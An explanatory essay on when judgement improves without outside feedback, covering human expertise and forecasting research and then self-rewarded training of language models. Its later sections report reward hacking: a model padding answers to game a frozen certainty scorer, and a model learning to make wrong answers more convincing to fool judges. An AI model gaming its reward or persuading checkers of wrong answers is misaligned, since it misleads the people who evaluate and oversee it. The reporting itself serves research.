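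### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) tried to settle a long dispute about whether to trust experienced people. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. They did this well. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Even after seeing the statistics, he felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

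The two men agreed that both experiences were typical and that the difference came from the work. They hold that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a person notices a cue that brings to mind what usually goes with it. To acquire this skill, people need an environment regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen. They also need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues.

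Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive, though at first they can't say how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, the nurses identified several signs. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses had seen many sick babies, and they soon learned from the course of each illness whether they had been right. People who pick shares don't meet the first condition. If investors could reliably tell from public information that a share would rise, others would already have bought it and raised its price.

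An environment can be regular and still involve luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but better play wins more money in the long run, so poker can be learned.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise in test pilots, livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers and mathematicians. Mathematicians can check a hunch against a proof. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed like this. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that people can become expert decision-makers,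 but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

The account could become circular if researchers call an environment irregular just because the experts in it fail. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they infer from the failure of political experts that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Researchers can test for regularity independently by checking whether a statistical formula can predict the outcome from the same information. If it can, the environment has some regularity that the experts have missed or used badly.

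### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if feedback is absent or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. Meteorologists know a great deal about how weather develops, have current information, and find out the next day whether it rained.

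Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is a hospital ward in the early twentieth century. A physician there often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, and many of his predictions came true. He had plenty of experience and prompt feedback, but they led him to trust a worthless intuition.

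A later paper, *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, compares the setting in which people acquire information with the setting in which they use it. Learning is kind when the two match. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, credits the paper as the source of the idea. By this definition, learning can fail to be kind even when each piece of feedback is true, if the sample is misleading. A teenager whose father takes her only on quiet roads gets accurate feedback at every bend, but may still overestimate how well she will drive in heavy traffic.

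### The applicants nobody hired

Hiring unintentionally produces a misleading sample. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 identical jobs, and 80 of them would do the work well. A manager interviews them all and picks 20, but his interviews are useless, so his choices are no better than random. About 16 of the people he hires will succeed and 4 will fail, so he concludes that he is a good judge of people. He never sees that about 64 of the 80 people he turned away would have succeeded too.

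His success rate of 80 per cent only reflects the quality of the applicants. If 20 of the 100 had been suitable, the same useless interviews would have given him about 4 successes in 20 hires. A manager with real skill might double that to 8, but would still have more failures than successes. Judged by their hires, the skilled manager would look worse than the one who picked at random from a better pool.

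Even a manager who knows how many applicants are suitable would find it hard to measure his own skill. If 80 of the 100 applicants are suitable and 19 of his 20 choices succeed, he has done better than average, but a manager picking at random would do at least as well about one time in 20.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth built a formal model of this kind of learning in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) and summarised it in their review *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). The model combined the accuracy of a person's judgement with the share of candidates who were suitable, the share accepted, and any effect that acceptance itself had on the outcome. In the model, people could learn to be confident in poor judgement, and stay confident, under a wide range of conditions.

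Einhorn and Hogarth use a waiter to illustrate the effect of acceptance. He thinks he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. Suppose every customer would leave 15 per cent for good service and 10 per cent for poor service. The customers he picked out leave 15 per cent and the others leave 10, so each evening seems to confirm his judgement, even though the difference comes entirely from his service.

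Unlike the manager, the waiter could easily find out whether he is right. He could serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, then compare the tips. But if his judgement is good, the experiment will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that people often face this conflict between getting a good result now and learning whether their judgement is good, and that someone who understands the conflict may still choose not to learn.

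### Outcomes that people fill in

Hiring managers get selective feedback, because they see how an applicant performs only if they hire that person. Elwin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, tested how people learn from such feedback. People who had received it made decisions as well as others did, contrary to a common worry. They reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw. *Human Rationality Observing or Inferring Reality*, a thesis on the same question, describes how biased beliefs arise when people store such inferences in memory as if they were real cases.

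Suppose a manager with some skill hires the 50 applicants he likes best out of 100. Forty of them succeed, and 20 of the 50 he rejects would have succeeded, so the true success rate among applicants is 60 per cent. He would estimate 80 per cent if he remembered only the people he hired, and 40 per cent if he assumed that everyone he rejected would have failed. That assumption does little harm to his choices, because the applicants he prefers really are better than the rest. This may be why the people in the experiment decided well despite their biased beliefs.

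The assumption does much more damage if the manager has no skill. The manager who hired 20 people at random will remember that 16 of them succeeded and assume that all 80 people he rejected would have failed. In fact, 64 of those 80 would have succeeded, but he now has what looks like overwhelming evidence that he can pick good employees. Like the observers who learned to judge tilted stripes without feedback, people who fill in missing outcomes need to be right more often than wrong to begin with.

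### Do psychotherapists improve?

Psychotherapists see their patients week after week, but they can't easily tell what would have happened without the therapy or with a different approach. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, followed 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre for an average of nearly five years each. Earlier studies had mostly compared experienced therapists with beginners, who may differ in many other ways. This one compared each therapist's earlier and later patients.

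The 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire before every session about their symptoms, relationships and work. On average they improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as patients in clinical trials. But as therapists gained experience, their patients' average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations a year, which the researchers translate into one fewer success per 148 patients. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were, how long they stayed in therapy, and the therapist's age and earlier training.

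Results improved over time for 67 of the 170 therapists, though chance alone would produce many such improvements. Therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients beyond the second session. A replication by Germer and colleagues (2022) found largely no link between experience and results, so the small decline may not be general, but the lack of improvement was replicated.

The therapists had feedback, since they could look at their patients' scores whenever they liked, but the scores are too noisy to teach one person much. Individual patients' improvement had a standard deviation of 1.10, and the average therapist had 39 patients in the data. If a therapist compares 39 patients from before a change in her methods with 39 from after it, chance alone will typically make the two averages differ by about 0.25. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of 0.10, she would need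 roughly 1,900 patients in each group. She can't wait for that many, so she would have to learn from pooled research or from something more immediate than final results.

In a separate 2016 study, Goldberg, Robbin Babins-Wagner and colleagues examined a Canadian agency that measured outcomes and also had its therapists discuss difficult cases and practise specific skills. These therapists did improve a little from year to year. The study had no control group, but the contrast suggests that therapists benefit more from outcome scores if somebody helps them work out what to do differently.

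Therapists' own impressions are a poor substitute for external feedback. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they had developed over their careers. They also cite Corinne Hannan and colleagues (2005), who asked therapists to predict which of 550 patients would end up worse. The therapists named three patients, only one of whom was among the 40 who got worse.

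### Political experts and how to score them

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who advised or commented on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events, which stopped them from claiming later that a vague prediction had come true. He collected some 82,000 estimates from 284 experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

He scored the estimates with a rule based on the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier had devised for weather forecasts:

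score = average of (*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score can't be improved by pretending to be more or less sure than one is, because a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability she believes.

Suppose an expert considers 20 events, half of which will happen. She gives ten of them a 90 per cent chance, and seven happen. She gives the other ten a 10 per cent chance, and three happen. Her score is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50 per cent every time. Yet she does know something, since the events she thought likely happened more than twice as often as the others. If she had said 70 and 30 per cent, her score would have improved to 0.21.

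Tetlock separated these two qualities by splitting the score into three parts:

score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − discrimination

where *b* is the share of events that happened, here 0.5. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. For this expert it is (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies differ from the overall rate, which is (0.7 − 0.5)², also 0.04. Her overconfidence cancels her knowledge.

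The experts in Tetlock's study did little better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Kahneman and Klein describe them as no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts. However, the non-specialists in Tetlock's comparison were mostly experts from other fields, and both groups beat undergraduates. His results are therefore slightly more favourable to education than Kahneman and Klein's description suggests, although specialist knowledge added very little beyond general knowledge.

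Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds made better forecasts than those who explained everything with one big theory. Experts in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Even when experts received feedback that a forecast had failed, many explained it away by saying that the forecast had almost come true, that it would come true later, or that an unforeseeable event had intervened.

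### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament among five university groups to find out whether people could forecast better. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions such as whether any country would leave the euro within a few months. Most questions resolved within a year, and the volunteers saw their Brier scores as the answers came in.

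In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers and colleagues reported results from the first two years of the tournament. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened. They also assigned some to work in teams and others alone. After the first year, they grouped the top 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. Training and teamwork both improved calibration and discrimination, and the superforecaster teams did better still.

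Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) later found that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone, and that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had depended only on luck, about 2 per cent would have kept it, though working in elite teams could explain part of the difference.

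The tournament gives good evidence that training and teamwork help, because volunteers were assigned to them at random. It can't show how much the scores helped, because the volunteers in every group were scored. The training also told people how to think, which is feedback on their method rather than their answers. The tournament does show that people can judge political events fairly well when questions are precise and answers come within months. These conditions are close to the ones Kahneman and Klein set, and different from those in which pundits usually work.

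In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So Kahneman and Klein seem to have gone too far in treating all long-term political forecasting as impossible. The nuclear specialists had seen very few countries acquire the weapons, so they could hardly have learned to predict it by trial and error. They more likely relied on what they knew about governments and their weapons programmes.

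### Confidence, agreement and accuracy

An expert's confidence and her colleagues' agreement with her can both grow without her judgements becoming more accurate, though people often take either one as a sign of accuracy.

In 1965, Stuart Oskamp found that reading more about a patient raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. He gave clinical psychologists and students a real patient's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him, each with five options, and estimated how many they had got right. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that their estimates rose from 33 to 53 per cent, while their actual score rose from 26 to 28 per cent. Guessing would have scored 20 per cent. The textbook also describes experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1977), including one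 on whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, in which people were 65 to 70 per cent confident but right about half the time.

Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, regardless of its quality. A long life story makes a patient seem coherent, and two references from the same former employer make an applicant seem reliable, though the second reference adds almost nothing. People judging tilted stripes in the laboratory could use their confidence as a learning signal because it was related to their accuracy. Where confidence mostly reflects how coherent a story is, learning from it would lead people to prefer coherent stories.

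Agreement is informative only if people reach their opinions separately. Suppose three interviewers are each right 60 per cent of the time about whether an applicant is suitable, and half of all applicants are suitable. If they judge independently and all say yes, the odds that they are right are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 to 1, a probability of about 77 per cent. If all three are reacting to the same firm handshake, the probability stays at 60 per cent, although they will feel much surer after comparing notes. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn but gave too much weight to a player's looks. Scouts who share that habit will agree with each other even when they misjudge a player.

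Agreement matters because many professions use it to decide who is an expert. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify good fire commanders by asking their colleagues. But the physician on the typhoid ward could have had an excellent reputation among his colleagues while he was spreading the disease. Kahneman and Klein accept colleagues' judgement only where there is evidence that it reflects success, such as fires that spread less far.

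People also seem to need to see outcomes to learn when to trust their own judgement. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and others who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes tend to know the limits of their expertise and refuse to judge matters outside it. Financial analysts and psychotherapists get good feedback on some short-term judgements, and may become just as confident in their long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

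### Judgement that experience does not improve

The argument about general intelligence relies on the premise that people become competent even though nobody tells them whether they are right when they act. The premise holds for nurses and drivers, who soon see what happens. It is much weaker for hiring managers, therapists and long-range forecasters, who reliably become more confident with experience but often don't get better. This is a serious problem for a strong claim about autonomous judgement, because when people don't learn the outcomes, their self-assessment seems to suffer even more than their performance.

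However, people who fail to improve can still have some ability to judge. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated how that person weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

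The formula got its weights from the clinician's own decisions. It did better because it treated identical cases the same way, while mood, fatigue or the previous patient swayed the clinician. The clinician therefore had useful knowledge but lost part of its value by applying it inconsistently. A meta-analysis of 136 comparisons between professionals and formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine, is consistent with this. The formulas did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and neither was clearly better in the other 65.

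Such knowledge can come from teaching, books, or related cases whose outcomes were visible. A therapist can learn from controlled trials which treatments work, even if she could never tell from her own patients. Professionals can also look for faults in a plan before there is any outcome. Klein recommends the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. The team still has to judge which criticisms are serious, which depends on what its members have learned elsewhere.

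## Experiments on machines trained without human labels

Researchers can train two otherwise identical machines, one with a source of feedback and one without it, and compare the results. They can't do this with therapists or hiring managers. Most recent experiments of this kind use large language models, which companies first train to predict human text and then improve by reinforcement learning. The experiments usually change only the second stage, so even a model that gets no external feedback in that stage has already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

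### Where the verdict comes from

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, arrange training methods on a ladder according to what people must keep supplying while the model learns. On the lowest rung, people provide an answer or a judgement for every training question. On the next, they train a reusable judge that applies their standards to new answers. Higher up, rewards no longer depend mainly on human judgement, and higher still, the machine also generates its own tasks. On the top rung, which is still an ideal, rewards, tasks and skill would all develop together.

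| Source of the verdict | Example | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A rater picks the better of two answers | A judgement on each pair |
| A programmed check | A program compares an answer with a stored solution | The solutions and the matching rule |
| The world | A pole stays upright or falls | A standard for which outcome is better |
| The model itself | An answer agrees with the model's other answers | The questions |

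Training with verifiable rewards can still require human work. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, a program compared the model's answers to maths problems with the correct answers and ran its code against tests. Nobody had to read the responses, but each new problem still needed a solution or a set of tests. Yang and colleagues therefore put this method on the lowest rung.

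AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, mastered chess without human examples. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that it began with random moves, learned by playing against itself, and within hours overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. At the end of each game, it received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. It still had excellent external feedback, because the rules of chess determined the result of every game without error.

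Language models can also learn from tasks they make up. In Absolute Zero, a method described in the survey by Yang and colleagues, a model proposes programming problems and a Python interpreter runs the code to check the solutions. Proof checkers provide even stronger verification, since they accept a proof only if every step follows. But they can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

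In all these methods, something outside the model can contradict it. When the model scores itself, nothing does.

### A vote among the model's own answers

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a vote among a model's own answers. The model answers the same question 64 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A program finds the most common final answer and gives a reward of 1 to each response that reached it and 0 to the rest. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

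The size of each change depends on how a response compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If three of five responses agree, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each response in the majority gets an advantage of +0.82 and each of the other two gets −1.22. These numbers are the same whether the majority is right or wrong. If all five agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if the answer is wrong.

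The method raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with seven billion parameters, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, an American competition exam, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a broader test. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as the same model trained with the correct answers. The model trained on the test questions, without their answers, but it also improved on other maths tests that it had not trained on. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, its score fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

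Some of the gain probably had little to do with better mathematical ability. On the easiest questions in MATH-500, a smaller model improved from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent, while its average response shrank from about 2,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 600. Before training, the model may have been able to solve these questions but often failed to stop and state an answer.

A simple case explains when voting helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model that is right 60 per cent of the time answers it five times. The chance that at least three answers are right is

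10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

So the vote is right 68 per cent of the time. For a model that is right only 40 per cent of the time, that falls to 32 per cent.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a vote can be wrong. A model that usually gives the right answer may happen to give the wrong one more often in a small sample, and taking more answers makes this less likely. With 65 answers instead of five, the first model's vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time. But if a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more answers makes the vote more likely to be wrong, and with 65 answers the second model's vote would be right only 5 per cent of the time.

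Repeated training makes the difference larger. Suppose each vote among five answers raises the probability of the winning answer by ten percentage points, until the model always gives the same one. On questions it initially gets right 60 per cent of the time, it will settle on the right answer for about 82 per cent and the wrong one for 18 per cent. On questions where it starts at 40 per cent, these figures are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would be 50 per cent before and after training, even though the model would now answer each question the same way every time.

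Voting tolerates more errors on maths problems because they have many possible wrong answers. The right answer only has to appear more often than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5 per cent of the time, the right answer will usually win the vote.

This still doesn't explain all of Zuo and colleagues' results. In one experiment, the trained model's average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of the original model's votes. If training had only made the model settle on its most common answer to each question, it could hardly have beaten those votes by so much. Practice on some questions presumably helped the model answer others, which improved later votes.

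Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong vote can produce many correct rewards. On AIME 2024, the winning answer was initially right only 37 per cent of the time, but 92 per cent of rewards were correct. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 17 give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right answer and 78 give other wrong answers. The answer given 17 times wins, but the 78 other wrong responses correctly get a reward of zero, so 78 of the 100 rewards are correct.

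That figure makes the training look better than it is, because in this example training reinforces 17 wrong responses and discourages the 5 right ones. Yet *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training on incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. The benefit may come from better ways of working that carry over to other problems.

### Certainty as a reward

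A vote requires answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, developed a method called Intuitor that needs only the model's probabilities. Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread:

certainty = −(1/*V*) Σ log(*Vp*)

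where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *p* is the probability of one of them, and the sum runs over all of them. The certainty of a response is the average over the tokens it contains.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. The certainty, which is calculated without using the correct answer, is 0 if each token has a probability of 0.25. It is 0.43 if one token has 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

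The model writes seven responses to each problem, and training reinforces those with above-average certainty. This resembles the confidence prediction error in the tilted-stripes experiment, where the women's unusually confident judgements served as the reward.

Zhao and colleagues used three methods to train a three-billion-parameter model on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows the model's percentage scores after training.

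| Source of reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Own certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for certainty worked almost as well as rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, although the model had practised only mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the certainty reward covers the reasoning as well as the final answer.

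A gain alone does not prove that the reward contained useful information. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which even random rewards improved some models, apparently because training brought out abilities they already had. When Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards, performance collapsed, so certainty did seem to matter in their experiments. But their smallest model started at 0.2 per cent on school maths because it produced repetitive nonsense, and it reached 71.1 per cent after training. Most of that gain must have come from learning to give a coherent answer, because the model can't have learned that much mathematics from its own certainty.

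In another experiment, the researchers used a frozen copy of the original model to measure certainty. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This text was highly predictable to the frozen copy, which gave it a high score while accuracy collapsed. The problem did not appear when the model being trained measured its own certainty, so that the measure changed as the model did. Using a separate model to score answers is therefore not enough to keep a learner accurate if the scores reward the wrong thing.

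### Why the improvement stops

Longer training often undoes the gains. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that accuracy eventually fell with every self-scoring method tested. The accuracy of the weakest model, Llama3.1-8B, fell immediately with all of them. Zuo and colleagues had improved a version of the same model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so a model's earlier training seems to matter as much as its size.

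To get the best results, the researchers in this study stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of problems was highest, because further training would eventually have made the model worse. Nobody told the model whether its responses were right, but the researchers needed the correct answers to those problems to know when to stop.

According to Yang and colleagues, models trained for a long time on majority votes can end up giving the same template answer to different questions. Their repeated answers to each question then all match, so they earn the full reward. Models trained to be certain can become overconfident and leave out connecting steps in their reasoning. Changing the training settings can delay these failures, but it doesn't provide evidence about which answers are right.

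More practice questions do not necessarily help. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains this by separating what a model learns about each question from habits that affect all of them, such as a general preference for one answer. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the model practises each one a tenth as often, so its preference for a particular answer to each question strengthens more slowly. But every question can strengthen the shared habit, so the habit grows as fast as before. With enough questions, it comes to determine the model's answers before the question-specific learning does.

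This account agrees with the finding of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that small sets of questions prevent collapse. That finding isn't a general rule, because *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* also finds that adding questions may no longer cause collapse if what a model learns about one question carries over to others. In one setting, removing the shared habit prevented collapse entirely, but in a neural network another shared habit then took its place.

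*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding a model's average certainty leads to lasting improvement. Its method instead compares responses at several levels of certainty and uses only some of the resulting signals. The paper reports better results than earlier self-scoring methods, but all the rewards still come from the model's own probabilities.

### Bringing in outside evidence

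*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a common wrong answer earns rewards and then gets a larger share of the next vote. Checking responses with an external tool adds a little outside evidence, which can break this cycle.

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, apply the same idea to systems that search for information before they answer. A separate program groups answers that mean the same thing, then estimates how well the documents found support each group. The weight of a group is proportional to

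*m* × *e*^(η*r*)

where *m* is its share of the answers, *r* is the support from the documents and η determines how much that support counts. Suppose three of five answers name one city with weak support of 0.2, and two name another with strong support of 0.9. If η is 1, the first city's weight falls from 60 to 43 per cent and the second city's rises from 40 to 57. The minority answer now has the greater weight.

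The method also judges each step of the search. A step earns a reward if it makes the system's eventual answer more probable, and the reward is scaled by the weight of that answer. If a search raises the probability of the second city from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.57 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.52. Like temporal-difference learning, this gives the learner a signal before the search ends. Hu and colleagues report that, on seven tests, the method outperformed others that used no correct answers and came close to the average result of training with correct answers.

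When a model judges its own work in words, it can drift even further from the truth. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained to satisfy a judge learned to make wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. Some of these answers also fooled judges built on other models. In another experiment, a model that checked answers learned only from the majority of its own verdicts and eventually marked every answer correct. The researchers limited this drift by comparing its verdicts with known answers for some questions.

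These failures resemble the way people become more confident in a mistake when they practise without correction, but a language model can repeat the process thousands of times without other experiences interrupting it.

### Practice without any reward

Tolman's rats learned a maze before they found food in it. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can also learn before being rewarded. They first had the models answer questions, then trained them on all their responses equally, without checking any. In a second stage, they rewarded correct answers.

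The table gives the average score on six maths tests, in per cent, for the largest model of each of the two families.

| Training | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 49.0 |
| No reward | 22.3 | 52.0 |
| Reward throughout | 40.6 | 54.8 |
| No reward, then reward | 41.3 | 55.6 |

All six models tested on mathematics improved without a reward, and all six ended up slightly better if they had a first stage of training without one. Models that operate websites and phone apps showed a similar pattern, but with more exceptions.

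The advantage after the second stage is too small to be convincing. The largest was 3.1 percentage points, for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the six tests have only 30 and 40 questions, and five extra correct answers on those tests account for more than four-fifths of that advantage. If each stage ran for its full 500 steps, the two-stage models also had twice as much training.

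The Llama model's gain from the first stage is much too large to be chance, but the training may have included an implicit reward for short responses. The training formula divides each response's contribution by its length. At the first update, this has the same effect as a reward of 1 divided by the length, so a response of 200 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 2,000. Such a reward would help a model that used to ramble until it reached the length limit, and it may have helped the model trained by voting.

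Xiong and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that relies on a strong assumption. They compare the model that produces the responses with a reference model, and assume that any token the first model makes more likely than the reference does is at least as good as the tokens it makes less likely. If so, training the first model on its own responses can't make it worse. But the two models are normally identical when training begins, and the formula then leaves the model unchanged, so the proof shows how improvement could continue but not how it starts.

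The comparison with rats is also loose, because each turn in the maze showed a rat where that passage led, whereas a model practising mathematics had only its own responses to learn from. The experiment gives some evidence that practising without being told which answers are correct can make existing knowledge easier to use, but much less evidence that a model can discover something new this way.

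Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, built a learner closer to an animal. It is not a language model. It observes a simulated world, acts, and predicts what it will observe next, but the world never sends it a reward. A built-in evaluator measures the prediction error after each action. It gives a good score if the error then shrinks and a bad score if it persists or grows:

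score = 1.35(*n*₁ − *n*ₖ) − 0.38*m* − 0.75 max(0, *n*ₖ − *n*₁)

where *n*₁ is the size of the first error, *n*ₖ the size of the last and *m* the average of all the errors after the first. Errors of 4, 2 and 1 give a score of 3.48, while errors of 4, 5 and 6 give −6.29. The learner then subtracts the score it would have got by doing nothing.

This learner balanced a pole on a moving cart in a simulation for an average of 243 steps. A learner rewarded for prediction error itself, a simple form of curiosity, averaged 81 steps, and one with no signal averaged 9. In another simulation, Li's learner delivered taxi passengers successfully 99.9 per cent of the time.

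Li chose the evaluator, and the learner could not change it. When he reversed the evaluator's preferences, the actions it ranked highest changed completely. The experiment therefore supports the theory that evolution could give an animal a general standard and leave it to learn particular skills. This support is limited to simple tasks in which returning to a predictable state helps, since an animal that always preferred to do so might never explore.

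### How far supplied rewards have come

Self-scoring has had mixed results, while companies have made rapid progress with human text and externally supplied rewards. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games, is a good test of what such training leaves out. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by playing, although the game does register when they complete a level. People can solve all of the games.

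*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent when the test came out. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions.

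As far as outsiders can tell, this training still relied mainly on human text and on rewards that people or programs supplied. If so, a system trained with supplied feedback can later work out an unfamiliar goal for itself, and its training does not have to resemble its later use. But the games are short, and completing a level is a clear signal that the player has understood something.

Research seldom offers such a signal. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original projects rejected both results. Agents that can write and run an experiment may still be poor at judging what the results are worth, a skill close to what the AI researcher Steven Byrnes calls discernment. However, the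 study covered only two projects, and the original researchers may have preferred their own approach.

Mathematics offers a better signal because a computer can check a proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

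For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, the model's own judgement of whether its argument works hardly matters, provided the formal statement matches the claim. A mathematician has to check the arguments in the others. Lean can't be used to judge whether a theorem is interesting or to decide which problem to try next. If models turn out to be good at choosing problems, that would be stronger evidence of independent judgement than a large number of correct proofs.

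### What machines can establish about necessity

The engineering claim is that nobody can build a generally capable machine without autonomous learning. AI systems have already refuted narrower versions of it by solving hard maths problems and working out the goals of unfamiliar games without teaching themselves. Whether a machine must teach itself to become a good researcher is still open. Two rejected projects show only that particular agents failed, and better agents trained in much the same way might succeed.

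Self-scoring experiments support a different claim, that a machine can improve without verdicts from outside, but only for limited periods and in models that have already learned a great deal from people. They don't show that a machine could start this way. The models' collapse doesn't prove that self-evaluation must fail either, because agreement and certainty are crude ways for a model to score itself. A machine that could test its ideas against the world might keep improving for much longer.

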